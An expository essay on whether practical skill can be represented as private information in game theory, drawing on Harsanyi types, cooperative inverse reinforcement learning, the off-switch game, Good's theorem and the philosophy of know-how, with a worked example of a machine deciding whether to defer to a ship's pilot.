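# Whether practical skill can be represented as private information in games and assistance models

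## Hidden types, private signals and the choice of who decides

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as her own. The players often know different things. For example, a bidder at an auction knows what the painting is worth to her, but her rivals can only guess. Since the late 1960s, game theorists have modelled such situations by giving each player a hidden "type", a private description that only she can see. In the 2010s, artificial intelligence researchers adopted this method to study machines that help people. In these models, the person knows something the machine needs, and the machine must either act on its own estimate or leave the decision to her.

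A ship's pilot judges a harbour entrance better than a passenger would, and a modeller might represent this difference as private information that the pilot has. But much of the pilot's advantage is practical skill, which is not obviously information. Whether a hidden type can represent skill affects when a machine should leave a decision to a person, because a leading mathematical argument for doing so treats the person as a source of information.

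### A game with hidden types

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), a game needs at least a set of players, the actions open to each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns every outcome a number based on how much she prefers it. A Bayesian game adds what the players do not know. In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein's *Bayesian Games* (2001), a patient needs one of two treatments, 0 or 1, which are equally likely to be right. Three experts examine the patient separately. Each reaches a conclusion that is correct with probability q, which is greater than one half, and then recommends a treatment. The patient gets the treatment that most of the experts recommend. All three experts care only that the patient gets the right treatment.

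The *state* is everything relevant that chance has settled before the players act. Here it includes the right treatment and whether each expert's examination has misled her, so one possible state is "treatment 1 is right, and only the second expert got it wrong". Each expert sees only a *signal*, an observation that carries information about the state, possibly with error. Her signal is her own conclusion. Counting the experts' mistakes as part of the state is a standard convenience. Ohio State University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* explain that a modeller can always enlarge the set of states until each one determines every signal exactly.

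A player's *type* describes what she wants, knows or can do, and only she observes it. The three experts want the same thing and are equally accurate, so an expert's type is just her signal. In an auction, a bidder's type would be how much she values the object. A player's *strategy set* contains all the plans open to her, and each plan specifies what she will do after each signal she might receive. With two possible conclusions and two possible recommendations, an expert has four plans: report her conclusion, report the opposite, always recommend 0, or always recommend 1.

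In a *Bayesian game*, the players hold probabilities over each other's types and know how chance draws those types. John Harsanyi, the economist who introduced such games, argued that all uncertainty about a game's structure reduces to uncertainty about payoffs.

If q is 0.9 and all three experts report honestly, the majority is right with probability 0.972. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, which means that no expert can do better by changing her own plan alone. There is also a worse equilibrium in which all three recommend 0 whatever they find, since a single dissenting vote would not change the outcome. In this model, an expert's private information is her conclusion about this patient, while her skill is represented by her accuracy, which is part of the rules of the game and known to everyone.

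### Sharing a payoff with a machine

An *assistance game* is a game in which a human and a machine share one payoff, and the human has private information about it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it formally. The game begins with a random draw of a starting situation and a parameter, θ, that fixes what each outcome is worth. The human observes θ, while the machine knows only the probabilities of its possible values. At every step, both players see the current situation and act, then see each other's action and receive the same reward.

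The shared payoff rewards the human for teaching and the machine for learning, so neither has to be instructed to do so. In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. She first makes two items in any mix, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples and would make two of them if she were working alone. But a machine that sees two staples may well make 90 more, which are worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. Making one of each is worth 0.02 less to her than making two staples, but it can lead the machine to make 50 of each.

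In this example θ is a matter of taste, but later work reads it more broadly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, let it stand for any information that encodes the shared goal, such as the tests that software has to pass. In their experiments it was the plan of a house in the building game Minecraft, one of more than 10^400 possible plans. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a simplified version with many rounds. In each round the human observes a hidden state and acts, the machine sees only her action and responds, and both collect the same reward. The mathematics is the same whether the hidden item is a wish or a fact about the world, but in every version it is something that the human *observes*. This matters for whether an expert's knowledge can be represented in the same way.

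The *off-switch game* is an assistance game in which the machine can act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to allow or stop the action. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, devised it to study whether a machine would have reason to let people turn it off. The machine moves first. Write U for what the action is worth to the human, and set the worth of switching off at 0. The payoffs, which both sides share, are then:

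| Machine's move | Human would stop it | Human would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the human | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows U, which is her type, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it. To *defer* is to choose the top row, which means leaving the decision to the human and abiding by it. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) stress in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the game models any situation in which a machine can hand a decision to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a machine that knew the human's wishes exactly could lack a key fact that she has, and so choose a course she knows to be disastrous. The human's advantage could therefore come from expertise as well as from knowing her own wishes.

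If the human never errs, waiting is never worse than the other two moves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning exactly analogous to an older theorem about the value of information.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for an agent sure to update by Bayes' rule. Expected value is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, and Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

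The proof is that a person who chooses now must pick one act to cover every answer she might have received, while a person who looks first can pick a different act for each answer or the same act every time. In Schwarz's compact version, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, choosing now yields the maximum of an average, which can never be larger than the average of the maxima that looking first yields.

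In *Don't Look Now*, for example, Ahmed and Salow imagine a punter who can bet a dollar on the horse Red Rum at even odds, and who can first listen to a free tip. Suppose the horse has an even chance of winning, the tipster forecasts a win half the time, and the horse wins with probability 0.9 after a favourable forecast and 0.1 after an unfavourable one. Without the tip, betting and not betting are both worth nothing on average. With it, the punter bets only after a favourable forecast, and the opportunity is worth 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 40 cents. If the horse were more likely than not to win after either forecast, the punter would bet regardless and the tip would add nothing. This gain is an average, and the tip may mislead in any particular race.

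The theorem depends on each of its conditions. "Free" means that getting the information takes no money or time and gives up no other opportunity. Looking must also leave the facts unchanged, unlike the film comedian in Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* who makes sure a match is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that she will handle the evidence properly. Skyrms describes a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes, and who therefore does better not to look. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, note that the guarantee can fail in games, where other players may respond to the fact that someone has become informed. A shared payoff greatly reduces this last problem, since two players with a common aim could always agree on a joint plan that ignores the new information, but it does not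 help with the others.

### The pilot and the machine

A maritime pilot boards a ship to advise its officers in waters that she knows and they may not. *Remote Pilotage* (Bouyssou Chen, 2026) states that national authorities officially recognise the pilot's local knowledge, expertise and independent judgement. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) notes in a resolution on pilots that each pilotage area requires highly specialised experience and local knowledge.

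Suppose that a machine steers the ship and proposes a harbour manoeuvre. The manoeuvre is worth +10 if it is safe, −10 if it is unsafe and 0 if the ship does not attempt it. It is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The pilot can allow the manoeuvre or stop it. She has the same goal that the machine is built to pursue, and her verdict is right with probability q whether the manoeuvre is safe or unsafe. The example also assumes that asking her does not reduce the payoff, which is generous for a ship already under way.

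If the machine has nothing else to go on, acting at once is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0, the same as doing nothing. If it defers, only two of the four possible cases contribute anything. The manoeuvre is safe and the pilot rightly allows it, with probability ½q, for a gain of 10. Or it is unsafe and she wrongly allows it, with probability ½(1 − q), for a loss of 10. Whenever she stops the ship the payoff is 0. So the value of letting her decide is

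5q − 5(1 − q) = 5(2q − 1).

This is a special case of Wängberg and colleagues' main theorem, which gives the value of waiting for any mixture of gains, losses and human error rates. The printed statement of the theorem has an error in the subscript of the loss term, but the proof is correct on this point. At q = 0.9 the pilot's decision is worth 4, compared with 5 for a perfect pilot's decision and 0 for a coin toss.

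If the machine also has a sensor that is right 70% of the time in either case, acting on the sensor is worth 5 × (1.4 − 1) = 2, by the same arithmetic. A machine that has to choose between the sensor and the pilot therefore gains 2 by deferring to the pilot when q is 0.9, breaks even when q is 0.7, and loses when q is lower. The set-up gives the machine no reason to defer to the human other than the human's greater accuracy.

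Deferring to the pilot also differs slightly from the case that Good's theorem covers. Free information cannot hurt the punter in expectation, because he hears the tip and then chooses for himself. A machine that defers abides by whatever the pilot decides, so deferring can hurt in expectation. If q is one half or more, this difference does not matter, because a machine that heard the verdict and had no other evidence could do no better than follow it. But if q = 0.3, abiding by the pilot's verdict is worth −2, while hearing it would be worth +2 to a machine that knew her record and did the opposite.

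Much therefore depends on q, which enters the model as a *skill level*, a number for how often the pilot judges correctly. The model does not specify what that skill consists of. Her type, like that of each expert with the patient, is her conclusion in this one case, together with the facts about her that chance has already settled. Wängberg and colleagues model her errors differently. In their version, chance first draws the worth of the action and then draws whether the human will pursue what is good for her or its exact opposite. A pilot who is right nine times in ten thus pursues the wrong goal flawlessly one time in ten. The arithmetic is the same, but this is a strange description of a woman reading the water, and neither version represents what she is doing when she judges correctly.

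There are at least two ways to fill the gap. Perhaps the pilot has observed something, such as a sandbank that has moved since the last survey, and her accuracy reflects how often she has such facts. Or perhaps she sees only what the ship's cameras also record, but is good at judging what a ship of this size will do in this wind. In that case her advantage is *know-how*, the knowledge of how to do something, such as dance the tango or ride a bike (Cath 2019, *Knowing How*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* credits Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) with bringing the distinction between know-how and knowing that something is so to the attention of analytic philosophers, who have disputed it since. Ryle held that they are different kinds of knowledge, and on the view he inspired, know-how is an ability or a complex disposition. If that is right, the pilot may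 have no further fact to report when the machine asks how she knew.

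## How game theory turns ability into information

A player's type describes what she can do as well as what she knows, so a modeller can give the pilot a type even if the pilot has no further fact to report. Two easily confused results in game theory support this practice. An argument from 1967 shows how to restate the machine's uncertainty about the pilot's abilities as uncertainty about payoffs, which a type can easily include. A theorem from 2010 goes further and shows that every extra ability can be described equivalently as extra knowledge held by the pilot herself.

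### Doubts about the rules of a game

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) analyses games whose players do not fully know the rules. If two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs, each firm's best price depends on its guess about its rival's costs, on its guess about the rival's guess, and so on. Analysing such a game seemed to require an endless chain of guesses. Harsanyi replaced it with a game that begins with a lottery, which settles each firm's costs and financial resources and how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees the results that concern itself and knows the odds for the rest. It can work out from those odds what its rival is likely to believe, so the modeller no longer has to write down the chain of guesses.

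For this to work in general, the lottery must be able to settle anything that a player might not know about the rules. Harsanyi reduced the possibilities to three. Players may not know what physical outcome a combination of strategies will produce, how much someone values an outcome, or which strategies someone has. He noted that the same ignorance can sometimes fit more than one of these categories. For example, an army may not know how many firearms of a given quality its enemy has. If a strategy is "fire half of your guns", the enemy certainly has that strategy, but the army is unsure how much destruction it would cause. If a strategy is "fire 500 guns", the army is unsure whether the enemy has that strategy.

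A game can represent skill in two ways. Suppose a long ship needs to turn in a narrow basin, and the machine does not know whether the pilot can manage this. The game can include the strategy "turn the ship", which only a capable pilot has, or the strategy "try to turn the ship", which every pilot has but whose outcome the machine is unsure of.

### From an impossible move to a ruinous one

Uncertainty about outcomes and uncertainty about their value are both uncertainty about payoffs. If Y(s) is the physical outcome of the strategies s, and X(y) is what the outcome y is worth to a player, then her payoff is U(s) = X(Y(s)), so anyone who is unsure of X or Y is unsure of U. Harsanyi also treated uncertainty about which strategies she has as uncertainty about payoffs. A strategy she lacks has no payoff, so he supposed that she has it but that using it would bring her an extremely low payoff,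 whatever the other players did. She would then never use it, which he considered equivalent to not having it for the purposes of game theory.

In the case of the ship, suppose that the machine can go to an outer berth, which is worth 2, or defer to the pilot. A capable pilot can turn the ship and dock at a better berth, which is worth 10. Any pilot can drop anchor and wait, which is worth 0. Once the pilot is in charge, the payoffs before and after Harsanyi's step are:

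| Pilot's move | Capable pilot | Incapable pilot, before | Incapable pilot, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the ship | 10 | not available | −1,000 |
| Drop anchor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the machine assigns probability 0.4 to the pilot being capable, deferring is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 in both versions, so the machine defers. The step changes only what the machine is uncertain about. The pilot now has both moves for certain, and the uncertainty is about what one of them is worth instead of which moves she has.

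The players also need a common list of the pilot's strategies. Harsanyi built it as the union S = S₀ ∪ S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ, where S₀ contains the strategies the pilot really has and Sⱼ contains every strategy that player j thinks she might have. The pilot herself is one of these players. He then assumed that everyone knows the combined list. In his view this loses no generality, since anyone who doubts whether the pilot has some strategy can doubt instead whether using it would give her a very low payoff. The probability stays the same, so a machine that gave 0.6 to "she cannot turn the ship" now gives 0.6 to "turning the ship would give her a payoff below −900", or some other very low figure.

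### Information and attributes in one list

After these steps, players can be ignorant only of payoffs and of one another's beliefs. Harsanyi sorted this remaining information by who knows it. Whatever everyone knows becomes part of the fixed description of the game. When nobody knows something, each player averages over the possibilities using her own probabilities. That leaves a list for each player, c = (a, b), and each possible value of the list is a type. Here a is what she knows about payoffs that some of the others do not, and b is whatever the others may not know about her beliefs.

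He called the list an "information vector" because it contains all the information she has beyond what everyone has. He also called it an "attribute vector" because it describes her physical, social and psychological attributes, and the physical and human resources she can draw on.

We can picture the opening lottery as assigning a player her attributes or as drawing the player herself from a population whose members have different attributes. The second picture suits skill well. Suppose a port sends a pilot from its roster, 40% of the pilots on the roster can turn a long ship in the basin, and the machine cannot tell which kind has come aboard. The pilot need not have received a message or noticed anything about the harbour. Harsanyi assumed that both players know the odds, here the 40%, though he later extended the theory to players whose beliefs do not fit any single set of odds.

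"Capable" is therefore both an attribute of the pilot and private information, since she knows she is capable and the machine does not. The information is only *that* she can turn the ship. Learning this would give the machine more reason to defer, because deferring would then be worth 10 instead of 4, but it would not make the machine any better at turning the ship.

### What the reduction assumes

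The pooled list can include things the machine has never considered. For example, the pilot might be able to turn the ship by dragging an anchor, when the machine's designers thought only of tugs. Assuming that everyone knows the list then gives the machine an idea it did not have. Harsanyi's argument applies to a machine that is unsure whether the pilot can do this, but not to one that has never considered the possibility. A machine of the second kind may undervalue deferring to her.

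The pilot also has to judge her own ability. Harsanyi allowed that a player might not know her own strategies, but a ruinous payoff for failure is a poor way to represent that doubt. Suppose the pilot thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she can turn this ship, and a successful turn is worth 10. If failure is worth −1,000, trying is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −192 on average, so she will never try. If failure would really mean only a scraped hull, worth −5, trying is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, so she should go ahead.

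Here it is better to call the strategy "try to turn the ship" and to assign failure its true payoff. The pilot is then unsure what payoff she will get, but that does not make her irrational. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains that a rational player should know how she ranks the possible outcomes but may well be unsure which outcome an action will bring.

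The reduction also requires the player who lacks the strategy to be rational enough to avoid the ruinous move. Harsanyi's step lowers only that player's payoff, but in an assistance game the machine shares it. If an incapable pilot would choose the turn by mistake one time in a hundred, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 6. Deferring is then worth 4 − 6 = −2, so the machine goes to the outer berth instead. In the original game she could not have made this mistake, because the move was not available to her.

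The −1,000 was also arbitrary. Harsanyi needed only a number low enough to deter her, and −100 would also have worked. With −100, the expected loss is 0.6, deferring is worth 3.4, and the machine defers. So if the human is at all fallible, a modeller who represents her missing abilities in this way can stop the machine from deferring just by picking a larger penalty.

### When players doubt each other's rationality

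Even if the player never makes such mistakes, others may think that she could. In *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation*, Stuart and Hu (2002) examined how this affects the step from strategies to payoffs. The step appears to rely on the players being rational, and perhaps on common belief of rationality. In *The Power of Paradox*, Brandenburger (2001) defines a rational player as one who chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff, given her own probabilities for what the others will do. Common belief of rationality adds that the players believe each other to be rational, believe that the others believe this, and so on. He considers this a very demanding condition, and sees nothing unrealistic in a player who is rational but not quite sure that her opponent is.

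Stuart and Hu showed that a conclusion that holds in the original game may fail after the step if there is no common belief of rationality. A coin game that Brandenburger discusses can be adapted to show how. Ann starts with two stacks of coins in front of her, worth $2 and $1. She can take the larger stack and leave Bob the smaller, or pass both to him, in which case an umpire adds $2 to the larger. Bob can then take $4 and leave her $1, or pass both back, in which case the umpire adds $2 to the smaller. Now Ann can take $4 and leave Bob $3. If she passes again, the umpire adds $2 to the larger stack and the game ends with $6 for Bob and $3 for Ann.

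Reasoning backwards from the last turn suggests that Ann should take $2 at once, because she would take the $4 at her last turn, so Bob would take the $4 at his. But Brandenburger shows that Ann may pass even if she is rational and believes that Bob is rational, as long as she also believes that Bob thinks there is an even chance of her passing a second time. Passing would then be worth ½ × $3 + ½ × $6 = $4.50 to Bob, which is more than the $4 he could take. So Ann expects him to pass and plans to take the $4 at her next turn. Brandenburger compares her plan to a bluff.

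Suppose next that the umpire has privately told Ann that she may not pass a second time. Bob does not know this, and when his turn comes he thinks there is a 10% chance that she is allowed to. Even if he expects her to pass whenever she can, passing is worth at most 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = $3.30 to him. A rational Bob therefore takes the $4, whether or not he thinks Ann is rational. If Ann believes that Bob is rational, she has no reason to bluff by passing, so she takes her $2.

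After Harsanyi's step, Ann can always pass a second time, but doing so costs her $1,000 if the umpire has forbidden it. Bob still gets $6 if she passes, because the step lowers only her payoff. If he thinks she is foolish enough, he may again give her an even chance of passing, whether or not she faces the fine. Passing is then worth $4.50 to him, so Ann's bluff can work again. In both versions, Ann is rational, believes that Bob is rational, and believes that he doubts her rationality. This last belief had no effect when the second pass was impossible, but it can change what she does when the pass is possible and ruinously expensive.

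Stuart and Hu also found a repair, using a model that Robert Aumann and Brandenburger published in 1995. In that model a *belief system* lists each player's possible types and gives each type probabilities for the other players' strategies and types. Players can hold mistaken beliefs and doubt each other. Stuart and Hu showed that with this model the conclusions can still hold after the step, even without common belief of rationality. In the coin game, a modeller could specify that Bob assigns zero probability to a forbidden pass, however foolish he thinks Ann is in other ways. Passing would again be worth at most $3.30 to him. The modeller would in effect be restoring the move's impossibility as Bob's belief that Ann won't make it.

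### Knowing more as being able to do more

In a remark in the same paper, Harsanyi connected knowledge and ability more directly by classing doubt about what a player knows as doubt about which strategies the player has. Suppose the machine does not know whether the pilot knows that a sandbank has moved. Only a pilot who knows can follow the plan "keep left if the bank has moved and right if it has not", although a pilot who does not know can still steer left or right.

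The effect is easy to count. Suppose that a safe opens with code A or code B, which are equally likely, and locks for good after one wrong attempt. A burglar who does not know the code has two strategies, to dial A or to dial B. The owner does know it, so she has four, as each of the patient's experts did:

| Plan | If A is right | If B is right | Chance of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dial A | opens | stays shut | ½ |
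| Always dial B | stays shut | opens | ½ |
| Dial the right code | opens | opens | 1 |
| Dial the wrong code | stays shut | stays shut | 0 |

We would ordinarily say that the owner of a safe can open it and a burglar cannot, even though he can make every finger movement she can. More generally, a player with m possible actions who can tell k situations apart has m^k plans. With three actions, an uninformed player has three plans, while a player who can distinguish four situations has 81.

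Good's theorem follows, because the informed player's list contains every plan on the uninformed player's list. The comparison also helps to explain why the theorem can fail when other players respond, since having more options sometimes hurts a player in a game. A general may burn the bridge behind the army so that the enemy knows the army will not retreat. Brandenburger calls the idea that a player can gain by discarding some of her strategies "strategic inflexibility". Knowledge can hurt a player in the same way if it gives her extra strategies.

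So more knowledge means more ability, at least in the sense of a larger strategy set. Gossner's *Ability and knowledge* (2010) proves the converse for games in *normal form*, which are tables listing each player's strategies and the payoffs for every combination of them. If certain players have more strategies in the second of two such tables than in the first, then there are two games with incomplete information that have exactly these normal forms, and in which the same players are better informed in the second game. Gossner concludes that more knowledge can always account for more ability, and that the two are formally equivalent.

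A locksmith who knows no codes might own four drills. Two of them each open half of all safes, one opens every safe and one opens none, so her chance of success is ½, ½, 1 or 0, depending on which drill she picks. A colleague who owns only the first two drills has a chance of ½ with either. The locksmith's chances are the same as the owner's, and her colleague's are the same as the burglar's. The normal form does not record where a strategy came from, so it does not distinguish the locksmith's advantage in equipment from the owner's advantage in knowledge.

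This example is far simpler than the general theorem. With two codes to dial, a player who can distinguish k situations has 2^k plans, so better information can take her from two plans to four or eight, but never to exactly three. But a locksmith who buys one new drill goes from two plans to three. Gossner's theorem also covers the locksmith's case, so some of its games must be structured differently from the safe.

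### What the extra states describe

Gossner shows that "there exist two games" with the right tables. It does not follow that the better-informed player in those games knows anything that the real expert knows. This is a point about interpretation, not an objection to the mathematics. In the safe game, the state is which code is right, and the owner could write that code on a piece of paper. The locksmith's drills can be equivalently described as teaching her a code, but the modeller invented that code for the description, and she has not actually learned one.

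To represent a pianist's skill as private information, a modeller has to invent states that are far from anything a player observes. A beginner can press any key on the piano, so the modeller might describe the skill as knowing which movements produce a certain étude. For this to be information about a state, these movements must produce the étude in some states, and different movements must produce it in others. Otherwise the pianist has nothing to find out. But the same movements work every evening, and chance did not determine before the concert which ones would work. The beginner may also own the score, which gives every note in order, and still be unable to play the étude.

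If the pilot has noticed that a sandbank has moved, she is like the safe's owner. The sandbank's position is a real state, and her type can include a real observation of it. If she is simply better than others at timing the turn, she is like the pianist. A modeller can still get the right payoffs by writing down states that she "observes", but these states are invented for the model.

If the machine can only act by itself or defer to the expert, it does not matter whether her advantage is a code she knows or a practical skill. Suppose that the machine's own best attempt succeeds half the time and the expert always succeeds. Deferring then doubles the chance of success in both cases. The distinction matters when the machine can also ask her a question and act on the answer. If she has a code, she can tell it to the machine, and asking works as well as deferring. If she has a practical skill,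 she may be unable to say anything that helps, and the machine's own chance of success stays at one half. A modeller who represented her skill as a code and then took the code to be real would wrongly conclude that the machine could ask for it and then do without her.

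## Whether knowing how is knowing that something is so

Some philosophers would say that the pianist's know-how consists in knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way for her to play the étude. If they are right, a modeller could list her skill among the things she knows without inventing a fact to represent it. But she still might not be able to tell a machine this fact, and the machine might not be able to use it.

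### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked an older version of this view, whose defenders he called intellectualists. They held that a person acts intelligently only if she first considers a proposition about what to do, such as a rule or a maxim, and then applies it. Ryle objected that considering a proposition is itself something that people do well or badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

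1. Anyone who performs an action uses her know-how.
2. Know-how is knowledge of some proposition.
3. To use her knowledge of a proposition, a person must first consider it.
4. Considering a proposition is an action.

Before a pilot can turn a ship, then, she must consider a proposition about turning ships. Considering a proposition is also an action, so she must first consider a proposition about how to do that, and so on without end, and she would never give her first order. Ryle compares this to a world where nobody can get a loan because nobody has any money.

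Intellectualists can escape the regress by giving up the third premise. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that someone leaving a room shows she knows that turning the knob opens the door, even if she turns it without thinking. Intellectualists can also restrict the first premise to things people do on purpose, so that a clown's tumble uses know-how but a clumsy man's trip does not. A driver who brakes at a red light does not deliberately consider the proposition that the light is red, so considering it requires no further know-how and the regress stops. Weatherson tried to restart it in 2017 by arguing that people can do things intelligently without intending to, such as remembering to check the blind spot. The regress may also count against Ryle. Stanley argues that if using knowledge of a fact always takes further know-how, then using know-how should too.

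The regress is therefore an argument against the idea that skill requires thinking beforehand, and some scholars believe Ryle intended it to show only that. A person might still have a skill by knowing a fact that she uses without thinking about it.

Another of Ryle's examples is harder to answer. A clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and still plays stupidly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or he may not see how to apply it. A further maxim about when to apply the first would raise the same problem. Ryle makes the same point with a story from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil accepts the premises of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the first premises are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too, but still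 cannot see that the conclusion follows. In Ryle's view, he lacks the ability to draw the inference, and no extra information will supply it.

A standard Bayesian game cannot represent the pupil or the bad chess player, because everyone in such a game chooses the best plan given what they know. In the game, the bad player would play as well as the good player as soon as he had all the facts that the good player has.

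### A fact grasped in a practical way

For decades most philosophers took Ryle's distinction for granted, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Then in 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson published an article that reopened the question. Their argument starts from grammar. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows an answer to the question of where she could find one, and that answer is a fact. "She knows how to swim" has the same form, so it should mean that she knows an answer to the question of how she could swim. One answer is enough, just as a cook needs only one recipe to know how to make pasta. This gives a definition:

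*A person knows how to do something if and only if, for some way w of doing it, she knows that w is a way for her to do it.*

Critics reply that English may be a poor guide. Russian has a verb for knowing how to do something, *umet'*, which never introduces a question or a "that" clause.

The definition also has a more basic problem, the one Ryle raised with his chess player. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this, and it is true. She now knows, of a way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim, but she still could not stay afloat.

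Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner knows the right fact in the wrong way. A person can think of one thing in several ways, which philosophers call *modes of presentation*. For example, a man may know that the owner of a certain umbrella is late for a meeting without realising that the umbrella is his. The beginner thinks of the stroke as "what that swimmer is doing". To know how to swim, she would have to think of it under a *practical* mode of presentation, the way people think of a stroke they can do themselves.

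Many philosophers find the notion of a practical mode of presentation obscure, and Koethe suspects that it reintroduces know-how under another name. Stanley later tried to do without it by distinguishing two meanings of "you could swim that way". It may mean that you could do so after training, or that you could do so in your present physical state. The beginner knows only the first, while know-how requires the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Glick with a case against this proposal, in which a skilled swimmer loses her memory and forgets how to swim, although her body is as capable as before. She watches a film of herself swimming the previous day and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown if someone threw her into the water. The Encyclopedia concludes that intellectualists cannot easily avoid practical modes of presentation. Glick (2015),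 in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that these do not adequately solve the problem either.

Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the notion of representing a task practically less mysterious by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into operations that a particular machine can carry out directly, and combines them in ways the machine can also manage. Similarly, a person represents a task practically if she represents it through instructions she can follow. "Make a white sauce and fold in the cheese" might be such an instruction for a cook, but a beginner would need smaller steps, and might not be able to follow some of those. On this account, anyone who represents a task practically is able to do it. The account also explains why people learn skills gradually, since they can master the instructions one part at a time.

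Levy and Fridland object that the brain controls movement through representations that involve no concepts, so a theory about propositions and concepts would not cover them. Pavese replied in 2019 that these representations can be practical too, because they divide a task into the most basic operations the system can perform. This may save the theory, but it makes motor control part of what it takes to grasp the fact.

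The two sides now disagree less than it first appears about how a machine could learn from an expert. Ryle held that experts can show what they know but cannot tell it. Intellectualists hold that the expert knows a fact, but they accept that someone else can hear this fact, believe it and still lack the skill. They add that other factual knowledge is also hard to pass on. For example, an eyewitness to a murder knows what happened in a way that nobody can acquire just by listening to the prosecutor. So a machine may learn a truth when a violinist tells it "this is how I play it", without playing any better as a result.

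### Gaining an ability without ruling anything out

David Lewis argued that learning what an experience is like means gaining abilities rather than information. He was answering the argument that the physical sciences seem to leave out a kind of information, since no lesson in physics or physiology will teach someone who has never tasted the yeast spread Vegemite what it is like. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), Lewis replied that her first taste gives her no information, because it does not eliminate any possibility that was open before. She can now recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. This view became known as the *ability hypothesis*. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis listed the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising the experience.

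Lewis illustrated the idea with an imaginary device with two parts. One is a data bank, which stores what people tell it, reasons about it and answers questions. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown, and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. The data bank might hold a complete description of a pattern for which the device has no template. When someone shows the device that pattern, it gains the ability to recognise it, but no new information. Lewis allowed that one could say it had previously lacked "information in usable form".

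Lewis's notion of information is close to the one in game theory, where a player who receives a signal can rule out the states that would not have produced it. A skill is information in this sense only if gaining it rules out some state.

On Lewis's test, gaining an ability can still be a matter of learning a fact. A burglar who learns the code to a safe rules out every other code, and thereby gains the ability to open it. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* raises a similar objection to Lewis's own case: even if learning what an experience is like means gaining abilities, the learner may gain them by learning new facts. One has to check in each case whether the learner has ruled anything out.

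The ability hypothesis and intellectualism can both be true. Schwarz notes that Lewis did not mind if people called the change "new knowledge", provided that it did not exclude any possible worlds. After watching the film, the swimmer who lost her memory knows that this stroke is a way for her to swim. If her know-how returns the next day, an intellectualist would say that she now knows the same fact under a practical mode of presentation. Lewis could agree and add that she has ruled nothing out, except perhaps the possibility that she would not recover. A modeller can include "able to swim" in her type as an attribute, as Harsanyi did. But if the modeller lists only the states that she can rule out, the list is the same on both days, even though she could not swim on the first.

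### The robber who knows that some code works

Logicians who study games have separated knowledge from ability in another way. In an example from Jamroga and Ågotnes's *Constructive Knowledge*, a banker sets the code of a safe to 23087 and goes to lunch. A robber is standing in front of the safe. The right code will open it, but a wrong one will close the vault door and trap him.

The robber cannot follow the plan "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001", and so on, because the vault looks the same to him whatever the code is. Jamroga and Ågotnes therefore count only *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same action in situations that the player cannot tell apart. But the existence of a uniform strategy that works is not enough for the robber to know how to open the safe. If the code is 23087, "type 23087, whatever happens" is a uniform strategy, he is physically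 able to carry it out, and it would open the safe. He knows that there is a strategy of this kind, but not which one it is.

The difference is the order of two phrases. Let Q be the set of states the robber cannot tell apart, with one state for each possible code.

- He knows *that* a successful strategy exists if, **for every** state in Q, **there is** a strategy that opens the safe in that state.
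- He knows *which* strategy succeeds if **there is** a strategy that opens the safe in **every** state in Q.

With five digits, Q contains 100,000 states. The first statement is true, since each state has a code that works. The second is false, because any particular code works in one state and traps him in the other 99,999. If all the codes are equally likely, his chance of success is 1 in 100,000, even though he is certain that a successful strategy exists. Only the second kind of knowledge gives him the ability to open the safe. Jamroga and Ågotnes call it "constructive" knowledge, after the school of mathematics in which proving that something exists requires constructing it.

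One person can know which strategy works while another carries it out. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a company that hires consultants to work out a production plan, which its own managers and employees then follow. A pilot who tells the machine which course to steer has the same role as the consultants, as long as the machine can steer that course.

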